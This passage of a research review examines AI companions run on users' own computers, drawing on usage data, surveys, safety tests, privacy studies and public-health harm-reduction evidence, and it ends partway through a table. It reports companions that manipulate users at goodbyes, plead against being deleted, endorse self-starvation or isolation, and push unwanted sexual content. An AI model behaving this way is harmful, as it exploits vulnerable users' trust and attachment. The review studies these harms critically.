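The largest body of data comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analyses OpenRouter records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. It estimates that roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed in mid-to-late 2025, with programming second at 15 to 20%.

Sexual roleplay accounted for a small share of the programs using uncensored models in the GitHub census. Its share of the text, which is what OpenRouter counts, can differ because one popular program can generate more text than a thousand that few people use.

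None of this traffic is local, because OpenRouter passes every message to a provider. Aubakirova and her co-authors, who work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, point out that small models are the ones people are most likely to run themselves, and that OpenRouter can't see this use. The 52% therefore shows strong demand for roleplay with open-weight models, but it doesn't measure how much roleplay happens locally.

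The figure is also a share of tokens, not of people, and front-ends resend the conversation with every message. If the instructions and character card take up 1,000 tokens and each exchange adds 200, then after 100 exchanges the conversation itself is about 20,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 1.1 million. So a few people with long-running stories can account for more tokens than many casual users.

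The labels are also rough. OpenRouter classifies about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who have agreed to share data in return for a discount. People with intimate conversations may be less willing to agree. The labeling software reads at most the first 1,000 characters, which in a roleplay prompt may cover only the general instruction and part of the character card, so a scene that turns sexual later might still be labeled as a game. Across all models, open and proprietary, the software put nearly 60% of roleplay tokens under role-playing games, 15.6% under resources for writers and 15.4% under adult content. There is no label for friendship or romance, so the data can't distinguish a person who talks to the same AI partner every night from one who is playing a fantasy adventure.

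Proprietary models, whose developers don't release the weights, handled about 42% of the site's roleplay in late 2025, down from about 70% in May. That is still a large share, given that these models have a reputation for strict filters and the site offers hundreds of alternatives.

*Feedback*, an undated post on Google's developer forum, helps explain why some people use local roleplay software with a hosted model. Its writer uses the SillyTavern front-end with Google's Gemini and says that tens of thousands of others do the same. The post praises Gemini's knowledge, prose and capacity for very long prompts, and says that a deep story can run to between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. A prompt of that length would need a great deal of memory on a home computer. The writer would like Google to refine its filters to allow battles and crimes in fiction, but still uses Gemini despite them.

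The writer also insists that "We are not emotionally dependent on AI" and compares roleplay to video games in which players grow fond of the characters. That may be true of many people who use this software, and roleplay is not the same thing as companionship. But the writer is one customer lobbying a company and can't know how thousands of strangers feel. The figures offered for the size of the community are weak too. They include more than 700,000 subscribers to r/LocalLLaMA, but that forum is about running models at home, so its membership is a poor measure of how many people use Gemini.

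The post can't show how many front-end users connect to commercial models, but together with the OpenRouter data, it supports the earlier warning that running a front-end locally is poor evidence that the model is local too.

### Age, sex, loneliness and hours of use

Several recent surveys describe people who use AI companions of any kind. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) surveyed the British public, and *Measuring Machine Companionship* (2025) surveyed adults who already had a companion. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied only people in a close relationship with a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT.

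| Survey | Who answered | Use |
|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models in the UK* | UK respondents | 20% had ever used a companion; 44% of these did so at least weekly |
| *Neural steering vectors* | 2,028 UK adults | 33% had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily |
| *Measuring Machine Companionship* | 467 companion users, average age 38, about half of them women | 5.5 hours a week on average |
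| Lee, Bo and colleagues | 43 people, 79% of them women, most often aged 35 to 44 | Relationships had lasted 10 months on average |

The two British totals differ largely because the survey questions were different. One question was about companions and gave Replika and Character.AI as examples, while the other covered anyone who had turned to a chatbot for company or support. Most of the people in the second survey had used a general-purpose chatbot.

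None of these figures separates local users from the rest. *Measuring Machine Companionship* classed every companion as based on a general-purpose model (75%), in a dedicated app (20%) or built into a social platform (5%). It would have counted a companion that ran on someone's own computer in one of these groups, most likely the first.

The average was 5.5 hours a week, but answers ranged from five minutes to 63 hours, or nine hours a day. Some answers must be mistaken, since at least one respondent reported a companion more than 44 years old. But if a few users of hosted companions really do spend most of their waking hours with them, some local users may too, with no usage limit to interrupt them.

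The proportion of women depends heavily on where researchers recruit. Lee, Bo and colleagues recruited from communities for people with AI partners, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, so the 79% share of women is unsurprising. Eleven of the 13 people they interviewed were women. Eight of the 13 volunteered that they were neurodivergent, about half described past trauma, and two said the companion had made them less lonely. Because the interviewees belonged to such communities and were willing to talk for an hour, these proportions can't be applied to companion users as a whole, much less to people who run companions locally.

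The survey by Zufferey and colleagues is the only one of these that covers local use and emotional support together. Among people who used both local and hosted chatbots, 40% turned to the hosted ones for emotional support, compared with 12% of people who used only hosted ones. About 80% of the first group had shared something about their mental health with a hosted service, compared with 46% of the second. People who used both seem to be enthusiasts who use chatbots for everything, rather than people who keep private matters on their own computers. The survey didn't cover what they told the local model, and the doubts about who really had one apply here too.

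No source here measured loneliness, diagnoses or hours of use among people with a local companion. Local users need a suitable computer and have to install the software, so they probably differ from the people in these surveys, but it is unclear in what way or by how much. The sources also don't establish whether minors use local companions, because the companion-user surveys covered adults, and neither the forum study nor the data from exposed servers included users' ages.

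### Do people go local when a service changes or closes?

No provider can withdraw a local model, which may attract people whose hosted companion has changed or disappeared. Members of r/LocalLLaMA mentioned reliability as one attraction of local models. Two recent events offer a partial test of whether many people switch for this reason.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and removed it permanently on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. Only 1,331 (2.3%) were mainly about alternatives, a category that included every other hosted service as well as local models.

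Wu also counted what people asked for. In 11,613 posts they wanted OpenAI to restore GPT-4o or keep it available. In 976 they asked for long-term preservation or independent use, which could mean archiving old versions or publishing the weights so that people could run the model themselves, so it is unknown how many of the 976 asked for local use. All the posts in the dataset came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, so there may be fewer people making these requests than posts. Wu has not yet checked this part of the model's sorting against human judgement.

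These posts express wishes, and the hashtag is a poor place to look for people who have left. The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "voice", or complaining about a service that gets worse, from "exit", or leaving it. People who post #keep4o have chosen voice, while someone who gave up on OpenAI and set up a local model may never have posted. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest and has the same limitation. It found expressions of attachment to GPT-4o in about 27% of the posts, which may explain why so many people asked for the model's return. That attachment also makes a local replacement less satisfying, because GPT-4o's weights are not public and no home computer can run it.

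Lee, Bo and colleagues have better evidence about actual moves. They gathered their data between October and December 2025, after the first removal but before the final retirement. Several of their interviewees had moved a companion away from ChatGPT, usually by copying the companion's instructions and past conversations to another service. They named four hosted services, Claude, Grok, Gemini and Le Chat, and one person had tried a local model. That person also used ChatGPT and Grok.

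Reddit discussions also suggest that people who want to leave one provider usually find another. Lee, Bo and colleagues used software to sort 2,000 threads from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI into topics. It placed 156 under experiences with different models and moving between platforms, and 25 under local models, migration and backups. Some people in those 25 threads only wanted a copy of their chats. The study probably undercounts local users, because it recruited people who had a relationship with a general-purpose chatbot, and anyone who had gone fully local might no longer visit a community centred on ChatGPT.

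A user leaving one hosted service can join another in minutes and get a large model, while running a companion locally requires equipment, installation and often a less capable model. In either case, the user can bring the text of the relationship but not the model weights that produced the familiar voice. One interviewee who had moved to Grok found the companion much the same, only "maybe a little less poetic".

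The companion's messages can also influence a user's decision to move it. Many interviewees said their companion had encouraged them to transfer it elsewhere, and some, including the person who tried a local model, received messages that expressed panic or a fear of disappearing. Such messages continue the story in the model's prompt, but a user who takes them as a plea for rescue may feel obliged to act.

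The second event was the bankruptcy of Character.AI, a large companion service, on 12 October 2026. It has not yet been much of a test, because the service has not closed. In its October statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said that the service was still running and would shut down only if no suitable buyer came forward. In December it announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would continue. Under-18s' accounts will not transfer to the buyer, so minors may have the most reason to look elsewhere. The October statement gives no figures on departures, and it is not established whether anyone has switched to a local model as a result of the bankruptcy.

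The earlier closure of Soulmate, a companion app, fits the pattern among the ChatGPT users. Lai describes research by Jaime Banks in which some Soulmate users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on another service, while others grieved for it as irretrievably dead. Banks studied how people understood the loss and did not report how many moved to local models.

The evidence for a shift from hosted to local companions consists of stated wishes, a small number of forum threads and one interviewee. Testing for a shift would require following the same people before and after a withdrawal to see what they used. Until someone does this, it is safer to assume that people use local companions alongside hosted ones than that they switch. If so, many people with a local companion also talk to a hosted chatbot, whose provider can see those conversations but not the local ones.

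### The missing number

Nobody knows how many people have a local companion, and the available figures measure other things. About 61,000 people commented on r/LocalLLaMA in just under two years, but that count covers all uses of local models. Besides the 400 llama.cpp servers, UpGuard counted some 20,000 exposed servers that ran another popular program, but a server may have one user, many or none. In the screening survey by Zufferey and colleagues, 6% of respondents said that they used only a local chatbot. If that held for the general population, it would mean millions of people in Britain alone, but the respondents were paid survey-takers from many countries, and some had probably misunderstood the question.

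Even a reliable count of people who run models at home would not show how many use them for friendship or romance rather than programming or adventure stories, or how many of those companion users chose an uncensored model. A general survey could settle much of this cheaply. It would have to avoid the word "local", which people evidently interpret in different ways, and ask those who have a companion whether it still replies when the internet is off.

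## What harm can a companion do when nobody else can see the conversation?

Research preprints appear to contain no documented case of harm from a companion that ran entirely on its user's own computer, though newspapers, court records or incident databases may hold one. Even if they don't, that would be weak evidence of safety, because cases tend to surface when there is a company to complain about. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which the mother of a Florida teenager alleged that Character.AI's design had contributed to his suicide. Lawsuits can show that harm is possible, but not how often it happens. After a similar death involving a local companion, there would be no company to sue, and relatives would have to find the chat files on the computer and realise what they were.

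Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from hosted companions, and it applies to local ones only if the cause of the harm comes with the download. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists eight possible causes. Two of them, commercial incentives and hurried product cycles, need a company, but most of the others don't. A model can learn clinginess from its training data, and software never grows old or dies. A companion that gives people what they want in the moment may also work against what they want for themselves in the long run. The paper presents these causes as hypotheses to test, but they are useful for sorting what other researchers have found.

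### Emotional dependence

Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with a model that anyone can download. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* tested five altered versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to warm, joking and full of professed feelings. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

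The warmer variants produced more attachment. On 100-point scales, people who had them reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended and 5.8 points more interest in future AI companionship than people who had the colder ones. People found the warmer variants 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Across all variants, 23% of participants grew more attached while liking the model less, which the researchers treat as a possible early sign of dependency. They estimate one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who talk to a warm variant instead of a cold one, or one for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal matters rather than politics.

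These effects are modest, and the sign is not a diagnosis. Using a warmer variant for a month made no measurable difference to people's emotional or social health, but the daily sessions were short, and some companion users talk for hours.

The same attachment would form with a local companion, because the variants differed only in how the model replied. Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm variant, and people liked the warmest one less. Someone who adjusts a character card until it feels right may settle on about the warmth that creates the most attachment. Giving the model access to earlier conversations had little effect, so the elaborate memory features of local front-ends may matter less than how the companion talks.

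AI companions do not seem to be habit-forming for everyone. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming. But such trials recruit people who agree to use whatever the researchers assign, and people who seek out a companion may respond differently. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes how dependence can develop as people confide a problem, receive support and increasingly return to the companion for reassurance.

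In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied people who had chosen their companions, using an open-weight model to extract 8,207 descriptions of exchanges with a companion from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. The model sorted the companions into ten roles, mostly friends (36%) and romantic partners (31%), and looked for six signs of behavioural addiction. Of the exchanges with romantic partners, 38% showed the companion changing the user's mood and 15% showed strong attachment. Disruption to work, relationships or personal goals was more common with companions that acted as a coach (25%) or guardian (19%).

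The study defines signs of addiction very broadly. It counted two signs when a user sent a companion a picture of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work, though a good friend can also change someone's mood. In a check of 40 exchanges, the model's labels for these signs matched human judgement 80% of the time. The percentages describe exchanges that people chose to post about, so they can't show what share of users are addicted. One community, r/replika, supplied 62% of the posts.

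A character card can give a local companion any of the ten roles, so the differences between roles would probably appear in local companions too. But the researchers excluded communities that mainly discuss technical features, where local users are most likely to post.

A smaller analysis, *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), found that 71.0% of 1,506 posts from a community for people with AI partners mentioned no harm, while 9.5% described dependency or addiction. These figures may understate the harm, because people who had a bad experience may have left the community or never joined.

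### Withdrawal from people

The longest of the recent studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Two other studies were experiments. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) had three groups of Americans discuss personal matters every other day with a model that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and gave a fourth group no AI.

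| Study | People | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural steering vectors* | 2,028 | Warmer and colder models, for four weeks | No measurable difference in social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Agreeable and neutral models, for three weeks | Satisfaction with real-life interactions was 5.51 out of 7 with the agreeable model and 5.70 with the neutral one; no difference in time spent with others |
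| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | Two weeks and one day without AI assistants | The two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person |
| Zhang and colleagues | 439 | Heavier and lighter users, without random assignment | Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and people who did so had lower well-being |

All these effects are small. In the Character.AI study, someone who used the app one standard deviation more intensely would score only about 0.02 standard deviations lower on well-being as a result of seeing less of other people. The direction is also uncertain, because the researchers measured time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey. People who already felt low or saw few friends may have turned to the companion. By the time of that survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI, so heavy use doesn't always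 last.

The experiment with ChatGPT users gives better evidence of cause and effect, and the difference in loneliness remained two weeks after it ended. But 84.4% of its participants used AI mainly for productivity. Some said they had asked friends, family or colleagues for help when they didn't have AI. A local assistant would displace such requests too, but this is little evidence about companionship.

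Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest a different route, in which people see their friends as often but enjoy it less. Participants who used the agreeable model felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, which seemed to explain part of the drop in satisfaction. In a separate test with 592 people, a single conversation with an agreeable model led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would take more effort to understand them.

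This harm would carry over to local companions because it comes from the model's agreeable replies, and local users may make it worse through their own choices. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled models, 54.6% preferred to continue with the agreeable one, often because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A local user can choose from thousands of models, request another reply or rewrite the one on the screen. Each choice can make the companion a little more agreeable, even if the user never decides to avoid criticism. However, 45.4% of people in the study chose the neutral or challenging model, and a local user who wants a companion that argues can set one up.

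### Delusions

Researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions, so the evidence is mostly indirect. In the trial of warm and cold models, a month with a warmer variant raised people's belief that AI is really conscious by 4.9 points out of 100. That belief could make a companion's claims about itself more persuasive, though it is not a delusion. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 4.6% of posts described confusion about reality or detachment from it, but nobody examined the writers or established the cause.

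Experiments on models suggest how a companion could reinforce a false belief. In a 2025 study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for warmth agreed more with users' mistakes. They also instructed two ordinary models to be warm. When users stated false beliefs, error rates rose by up to 12 percentage points in one model and 14 in the other, though the effect was less consistent than with fine-tuning. A character card that describes a devoted partner may therefore make even an unaltered model less likely to correct its user.

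A local front-end could strengthen the effect. If a user becomes convinced that the neighbours are spying and writes this into the companion's notes, the software will give it to the model as a fact whenever the neighbours come up, and the model has no other information about them. One of Eom and colleagues' interviewees worried about "AI-guided delusions" for this reason. The same thing can happen with a hosted companion that has a memory, but its provider can look for the pattern and change the model for everyone.

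### Suicidal crises and other emergencies

In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) tested two hosted companions without exposing vulnerable people to them. They created nine fictional users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, an eating disorder or the misogynistic outlook of an online "incel" community. A clinical psychologist reviewed these personas, and a language model then played each one, first in ordinary conversation and then in risky scenarios of up to 15 turns.

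GPT-5 classified 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies and 35.7% of Character.AI's 1,586 replies as harmful, although the study's breakdown by type of user adds up to 14.2% for Replika. The researchers chose scenarios likely to cause trouble, so these are not rates for ordinary use. GPT-5's labels matched human judgement on 86.8% of the 250 Replika exchanges that the researchers checked.

| Scenario | Harmful replies from Replika |
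|---|---|
| Active suicidal thoughts | 0% |
| Passive suicidal thoughts | 6.2% |
| Self-harm as a way of coping | 6.2% |
| Withdrawal from other people | 46.9% |
| Drinking or drug use after trauma | 56.2% |
| A pledge to restrict food | 56.2% |
| Fasting or exercise to make up for eating | 62.5% |

Replika did best when the danger was explicit and much worse when it had to recognise a harmful plan or habit. It told one depressed user, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." It also promised to support a user with an eating disorder in a plan to go a day without food. About 91% of its replies were supportive or repeated the user's own view, and these included nearly all the harmful replies. When a user announced a risky plan, 71.8% of the supportive replies were harmful.

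The scenario figures are based on very little data. The percentages in the table are consistent with about 32 replies per scenario, so the 0% for active suicidal thoughts may reflect just two conversations, one with a male user and one with a female user. The 0% doesn't show that Replika handles suicidal crises safely.

Whether a local companion would respond to explicit suicidal statements as well as Replika did depends on why Replika responded well. Replika's model may have learned to respond carefully, which another model could also learn. But if a separate filter caught the danger, a local companion would lack that protection unless the user had installed a filter. Local companions would probably still tend to support whatever the user says, since downloaded models also do this when someone trains or instructs them to be warm. Juneja and Lomidze's method would also work on local companions,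 and should be easier to run there because researchers would not have to automate a company's app.

Emotional dependence may make a bad reply more dangerous. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that advice from a trusted confidant can influence a user more than the same words from an impersonal tool. This effect is plausible but unproven, and it would apply to both hosted and local companions.

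### Why refusing is not the same as caring

To care for a user, a model has to respond to what the person needs, which may mean asking about their safety, disagreeing, or encouraging them to call a friend. Sometimes it means refusing, as when someone asks for help planning a dangerous fast. But a model that refuses every message mentioning suicide could still leave each person feeling dismissed.

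A model can pass a standard refusal test and still respond without care when a request looks harmless. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a test of how models respond to distress, includes simulated users who have become so dependent on a chatbot that nothing else matters to them. Such a user might ask about pills that cause deep sleep. The question alone gives a model little reason to refuse, so a refusal test would not flag a cheerful, factual answer as a problem. A caring reply would take account of what the user had said earlier.

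An uncensored model may therefore be no worse than an ordinary one at listening after an argument or calming an anxious person. In the persona tests, Replika gave no harmful replies in the four scenarios specific to anxiety, though it almost never refused or set a boundary. An uncensored model may do better when someone wants to talk frankly about sex, trauma or drug use. One person Eom and colleagues interviewed said a hosted service's filter had interrupted a harmless conversation about female sexual health.

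A companion with refusal removed may be much worse when the user needs it to push back. Fewer than 5% of Replika's replies redirected the user or set a boundary, but those replies were almost never harmful. If removing refusal also suppresses this behaviour, the companion loses one of the few responses that worked. Experiments by Goel and colleagues are consistent with this, since models with refusal suppressed engaged with more suicidal people but named the risk less often.

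Any account of the harm a companion can do in private is still partly guesswork, because Sokhansanj's compliance test can't show how an uncensored model would treat someone who drinks alone every night and asks it for nothing.

### Unwanted sexual and violent content

In November 2025, Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 long-term companion users from Reddit communities. The most widespread harm the users described was sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content that they had not asked for. One person used a companion to work through emotions, but it began to introduce a sexual fetish. Nothing the person tried stopped it, and they deleted the companion after two or three weeks. Another had lasting nightmares after a companion brought up sexual violence. Some users who complained said the developers blamed them for prompting the behaviour.

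A sample of 20 volunteers can't show how common this is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes 35,390 Replika excerpts that included harassment, violence and material about self-harm, but users had chosen which conversations to share, so the excerpts can't show how common it is either.

Local companions could well produce sexual or violent content that the user doesn't want. Someone may have fine-tuned the model on erotic or violent fiction, and a character card from a stranger may contain instructions the user has never read. Local users have better ways to deal with this than users of hosted companions. They can delete the unwanted passage before it influences later replies, inspect the card or switch models. None of this is certain to work, and it only helps after the user has seen the content.

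The interviews also revealed harm from safety measures. When one user expressed a feeling that triggered ChatGPT's safety system, the tone of the replies changed and a badge appeared. The user felt stigmatised and said it "feels like a punishment". A local companion without such a system would spare users this experience, but it would also leave those who needed the intervention without it.

### Use by minors

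Common Sense Media, which studies children's use of media, estimated in 2025 that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month (cited in Knox and colleagues). The estimate doesn't separate local companions from hosted ones. The trials described above give no results for minors, so the small average effects they found may not hold for teenagers.

Companies have not always protected minors. Knox and colleagues report that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Eom and colleagues interviewed someone who works with teenagers and expected them to get around age checks. Still, a hosted service can at least try to check age, and outsiders can press it to do better.

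A local companion has no age check. Running one takes suitable equipment and technical skill, and a teenager with a gaming computer may have both. There is also no account or subscription for a parent to notice.

### What changes without a company

No company profits when someone stays up late talking to a companion that runs on their own computer. This matters because *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when people said goodbye. The apps appealed to guilt, hinted at what the person would miss, or described physically holding them back, and these tactics made people stay longer.

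A local companion may still plead with its user to stay. Its model could have learned this from romantic fiction or from other companions' conversations, and the card may specify a jealous character. Commercial pressure can also affect the weights before anyone downloads them. Developers often train models on which replies people prefer in brief conversations, and the trial of warm and cold models found that warmth is most appealing at first. Its researchers also scored 100 leading models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking behaviour and found that scores rose by nearly one point a year.

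Hosted and local companions differ more clearly in how a user can lose them. One interviewee described a change of model at a hosted service as having a companion "ripped out of my arms". That can't happen to someone who keeps a copy of a local model. But the relationship then ends only if the user stops, which may be hard. Knox and colleagues quote Replika users who felt guilty about deleting a companion or leaving it idle. Some people may find it harder to make that decision than to accept a closure they can blame on a company.

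A local companion has no provider to detect a crisis, check the user's age or recall a faulty model. A user may lose a great deal of protection by leaving a careful hosted service for a local companion, but little by leaving a poor one. Replika and Character.AI, for example, could have intervened in the persona tests but still produced many harmful replies.

No study has compared similar people using local and hosted companions, so it is unknown whether the benefits of running one locally outweigh the harms. Stable adults who want privacy and continuity probably benefit most. People who are suicidal, becoming deluded or underage most need the missing safeguards, and they may be the least able to judge the risk.

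### How private is a local conversation?

Two of the 20 people whom Eom and colleagues interviewed had run local models because they worried about privacy. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested whether the software that runs such models keeps conversations confidential. They put unique codes into prompts, then searched for the codes in the computer's memory, files and network traffic. They tested llama.cpp and two popular programs for running models at home, LM Studio and Ollama.

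The researchers monitored 205 sessions with Ollama and saw no attempt to contact an outside computer. They also saw no prompts leave LM Studio. When running a model locally, the programs did not appear to send conversations to the provider or anyone else, at least in the versions and settings the researchers tested.

But with its default settings, LM Studio wrote prompts to an unencrypted log on the computer, where the researchers could still read them days later. Turning off one setting and restarting the program stopped this. The researchers found no such copies from Ollama. The person most likely to read a companion user's log is a partner, parent or housemate who shares the computer. Front-ends such as SillyTavern also save chats to disk, but a user who deletes a chat there may not know that the log holds a second copy.

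Prompts also stayed in the computer's memory after the model had replied. When 12 people used the same running program in turn, the researchers recovered text from 11 of them. Another program on the same user account could read this text, though in a related test none remained in the memory examined after the program had closed. For most people this is a smaller danger than a readable file, because reading the memory requires malicious software or some technical skill.

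Sharing a model creates a more serious problem. If a llama.cpp server had conversation saving switched on, a user with a valid password could load another user's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 attempts, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other user's secret. The flaw doesn't affect a server with only one user, but it could expose the conversations of friends who share a server.

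On 4 July 2026, the researchers also counted 32,723 servers running Ollama and 1,221 running llama.cpp that anyone on the internet could reach. They don't report how many of these servers were used for companionship or displayed private text, but UpGuard had already read sexual roleplay from servers exposed this way. The people using those servers may have believed nobody else could see their conversations.

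## What has harm reduction achieved where nobody supervises?

People do many dangerous things at home, where no doctor, police officer or company can see them. Public health workers often respond with harm reduction, reducing the damage an activity does without requiring people to stop it. *Harm reduction principles for healthcare settings* (Hawk, Coulter and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to clinics that supplied narcotics to dependent patients in the early 1900s. It became prominent in the 1970s and 1980s as a response to hepatitis B and HIV.

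According to *Expanding conceptualizations of harm reduction*, modern harm reduction began when activists and front-line workers illegally handed out sterile syringes, and public health bodies took up the practice because it reduced the spread of HIV. *Harm reduction workforce, behavioral health, and service delivery in the USA* reports that the Netherlands and the UK adopted harm reduction first, and the United States followed during the AIDS epidemic.

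Hawk and colleagues interviewed 23 patients and 17 staff at an American HIV clinic and derived six principles.

| Principle | What it asks of staff |
|---|---|
| Humanism | Respect patients, and recognise that a harmful habit also gives them some benefit |
| Pragmatism | Accept that nobody behaves perfectly, and don't assume that the patient's goal is to stop |
| Individualism | Fit the help to the person |
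| Autonomy | Inform and suggest, but leave the decision to the patient |
| Incrementalism | Treat any improvement as progress, and plan for setbacks |
| Accountability without termination | Hold patients responsible for their choices, but don't drop them for missing a goal |

One patient at the clinic injected drugs every day. A staff member told her that if she could remember to do that, she could remember to take her HIV medicine first. Her mother was astonished, but the staff member reasoned that untreated HIV would kill the patient before the drugs did. The patient's virus became undetectable. The clinic had suppressed the virus in 87% of its patients, but the study had no comparison clinic, so it can't show how much the six principles contributed.

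These principles assume that staff meet the patient, and syringe exchanges and supervised injection sites also have staff. Someone who runs an AI companion on their own computer may never meet anyone in such a role, so the most useful evidence comes from measures that have to work after a person has gone home.

Nobody seems to have applied harm reduction by name to locally run companions, so the evidence has to come from other fields. The harm reduction section of *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) recommends detecting harmful replies in real time, better governance by platforms, and audits in which users report bad behaviour. In May 2026, Brookings held an event on Gaia Bernstein's policy brief *From Bans to Recalls*, which proposes a public health framework for companion bots. Real-time detection and recalls both need a company that can see the conversation or withdraw the product.

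### Reach, uptake and effect

The share of all harm that a voluntary measure prevents is the share of people at risk it reaches, multiplied by the share of those people who use it and by the proportion of harm it prevents among them. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Reach | Uptake | Cut in harm for each person who uses it | Share of all harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optional tool | 20% | 30% | 40% | 2.4% |
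| Default setting | 100% | 80% | 5% | 4.0% |

The optional tool helps each user eight times as much as the default does, but only 6% of people use it. The default prevents more harm overall because most people leave it on. That advantage depends on the default reaching everyone. If it came with software that only half of people had, it would prevent 2% of the harm, less than the optional tool.

The calculation also assumes that the people who use a measure face the average amount of harm. The optional tool would prevent only 1.2% of the harm if the 6% who adopted it were cautious people who would have suffered 3% of the harm, but 4.8% if they were people in serious trouble who would have suffered 12%. Studies of real programmes seldom measure all of these quantities, but the formula makes their results easier to understand.

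### Making the product safer

Paracetamol is a common painkiller that can cause fatal liver damage in an overdose. Since September 1998, British law has limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Customers don't have to do anything to benefit. Smaller packs might help because many overdoses are impulsive. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* describes interviews with people who had gone to hospital after an overdose. Most had thought about overdosing only briefly, and the tablets were often already in their homes.

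In England and Wales, paracetamol deaths fell 27%, from an average of 212 a year in the six years before the change to 154 a year in the six years after it. Other causes could have produced the same drop, so *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* compared it with trends in other fatal poisonings. That study found little evidence that the rules were responsible, according to Buckley and Gunnell's *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* (2007).

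The dispute has continued. *Impact of different pack sizes of paracetamol* reports smaller overdoses, fewer deaths and fewer liver transplants in England and Wales, but no such improvement in Scotland. Ireland introduced stricter limits in 2001, and calls to its poisons centre suggest that overdoses became smaller over the next two years. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* links the British law to fewer deaths in both the short and the longer term, but estimates that paracetamol overdoses still lead to about 50,000 hospital visits a year. Smaller packs have probably made some overdoses less deadly, but overdoses remain common.

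### Equipping the user

In rural Sri Lanka, farm pesticides are a common means of suicide, and many attempts are impulsive. The World Health Organization, the pesticide industry and the International Association for Suicide Prevention promoted locking the pesticides away. Pilot studies showed that farmers liked lockable boxes, but nobody had tested whether the boxes prevented poisonings.

*Effectiveness of household lockable pesticide storage to reduce pesticide self-poisoning* (Pearson, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in 180 villages. The researchers handed out 20,457 lockable containers in 90 randomly chosen villages and none in the other 90. They visited homes to make sure that people had installed the containers. After that, they used only posters and a reminder at community meetings every six months, because a real programme could do little more.

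Over three years, the villages with containers had 611 cases of pesticide self-poisoning among people aged 14 or over, and the other villages had 641. After adjustment, the rate was 7% lower in the villages with containers, but this difference could be due to chance, because the results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to an 8% increase.

The researchers gave out about three containers for every four households, so poor reach can't explain this result. Pearson and colleagues point to other problems identified in earlier work. People lock their containers less often over time, and they struggle to hide the key from a vulnerable relative. Having a container at home can also lead farmers to bring back pesticide they would otherwise have left in the field.

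Sterile syringes, which people also take home and use unsupervised, have done much better. Hawk and colleagues cite a systematic review that found syringe exchanges were a cost-effective way to reduce HIV transmission. One likely reason is that a person who injects drugs needs a syringe anyway, so using a clean one takes little extra effort. A lock takes a small effort every day to guard against a crisis that the household may not expect. The person in crisis may also have the key, just as a companion user who installed their own safety filter could remove it.

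### Equipping the people nearby

Someone unconscious from an opioid overdose can't treat themselves, but a friend can give them naloxone, a medicine that quickly restores breathing. In the 1990s, community activists began giving naloxone to people who use drugs, because friends who also use opioids often witness overdoses. Training someone to use it typically takes about half an hour.

*Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* (Fischer, Asher and colleagues, 2025) combined 41 studies that reported the outcomes of 10,328 uses of naloxone.

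| Who received the naloxone to carry | Reported survivals | Reported deaths | Estimated survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
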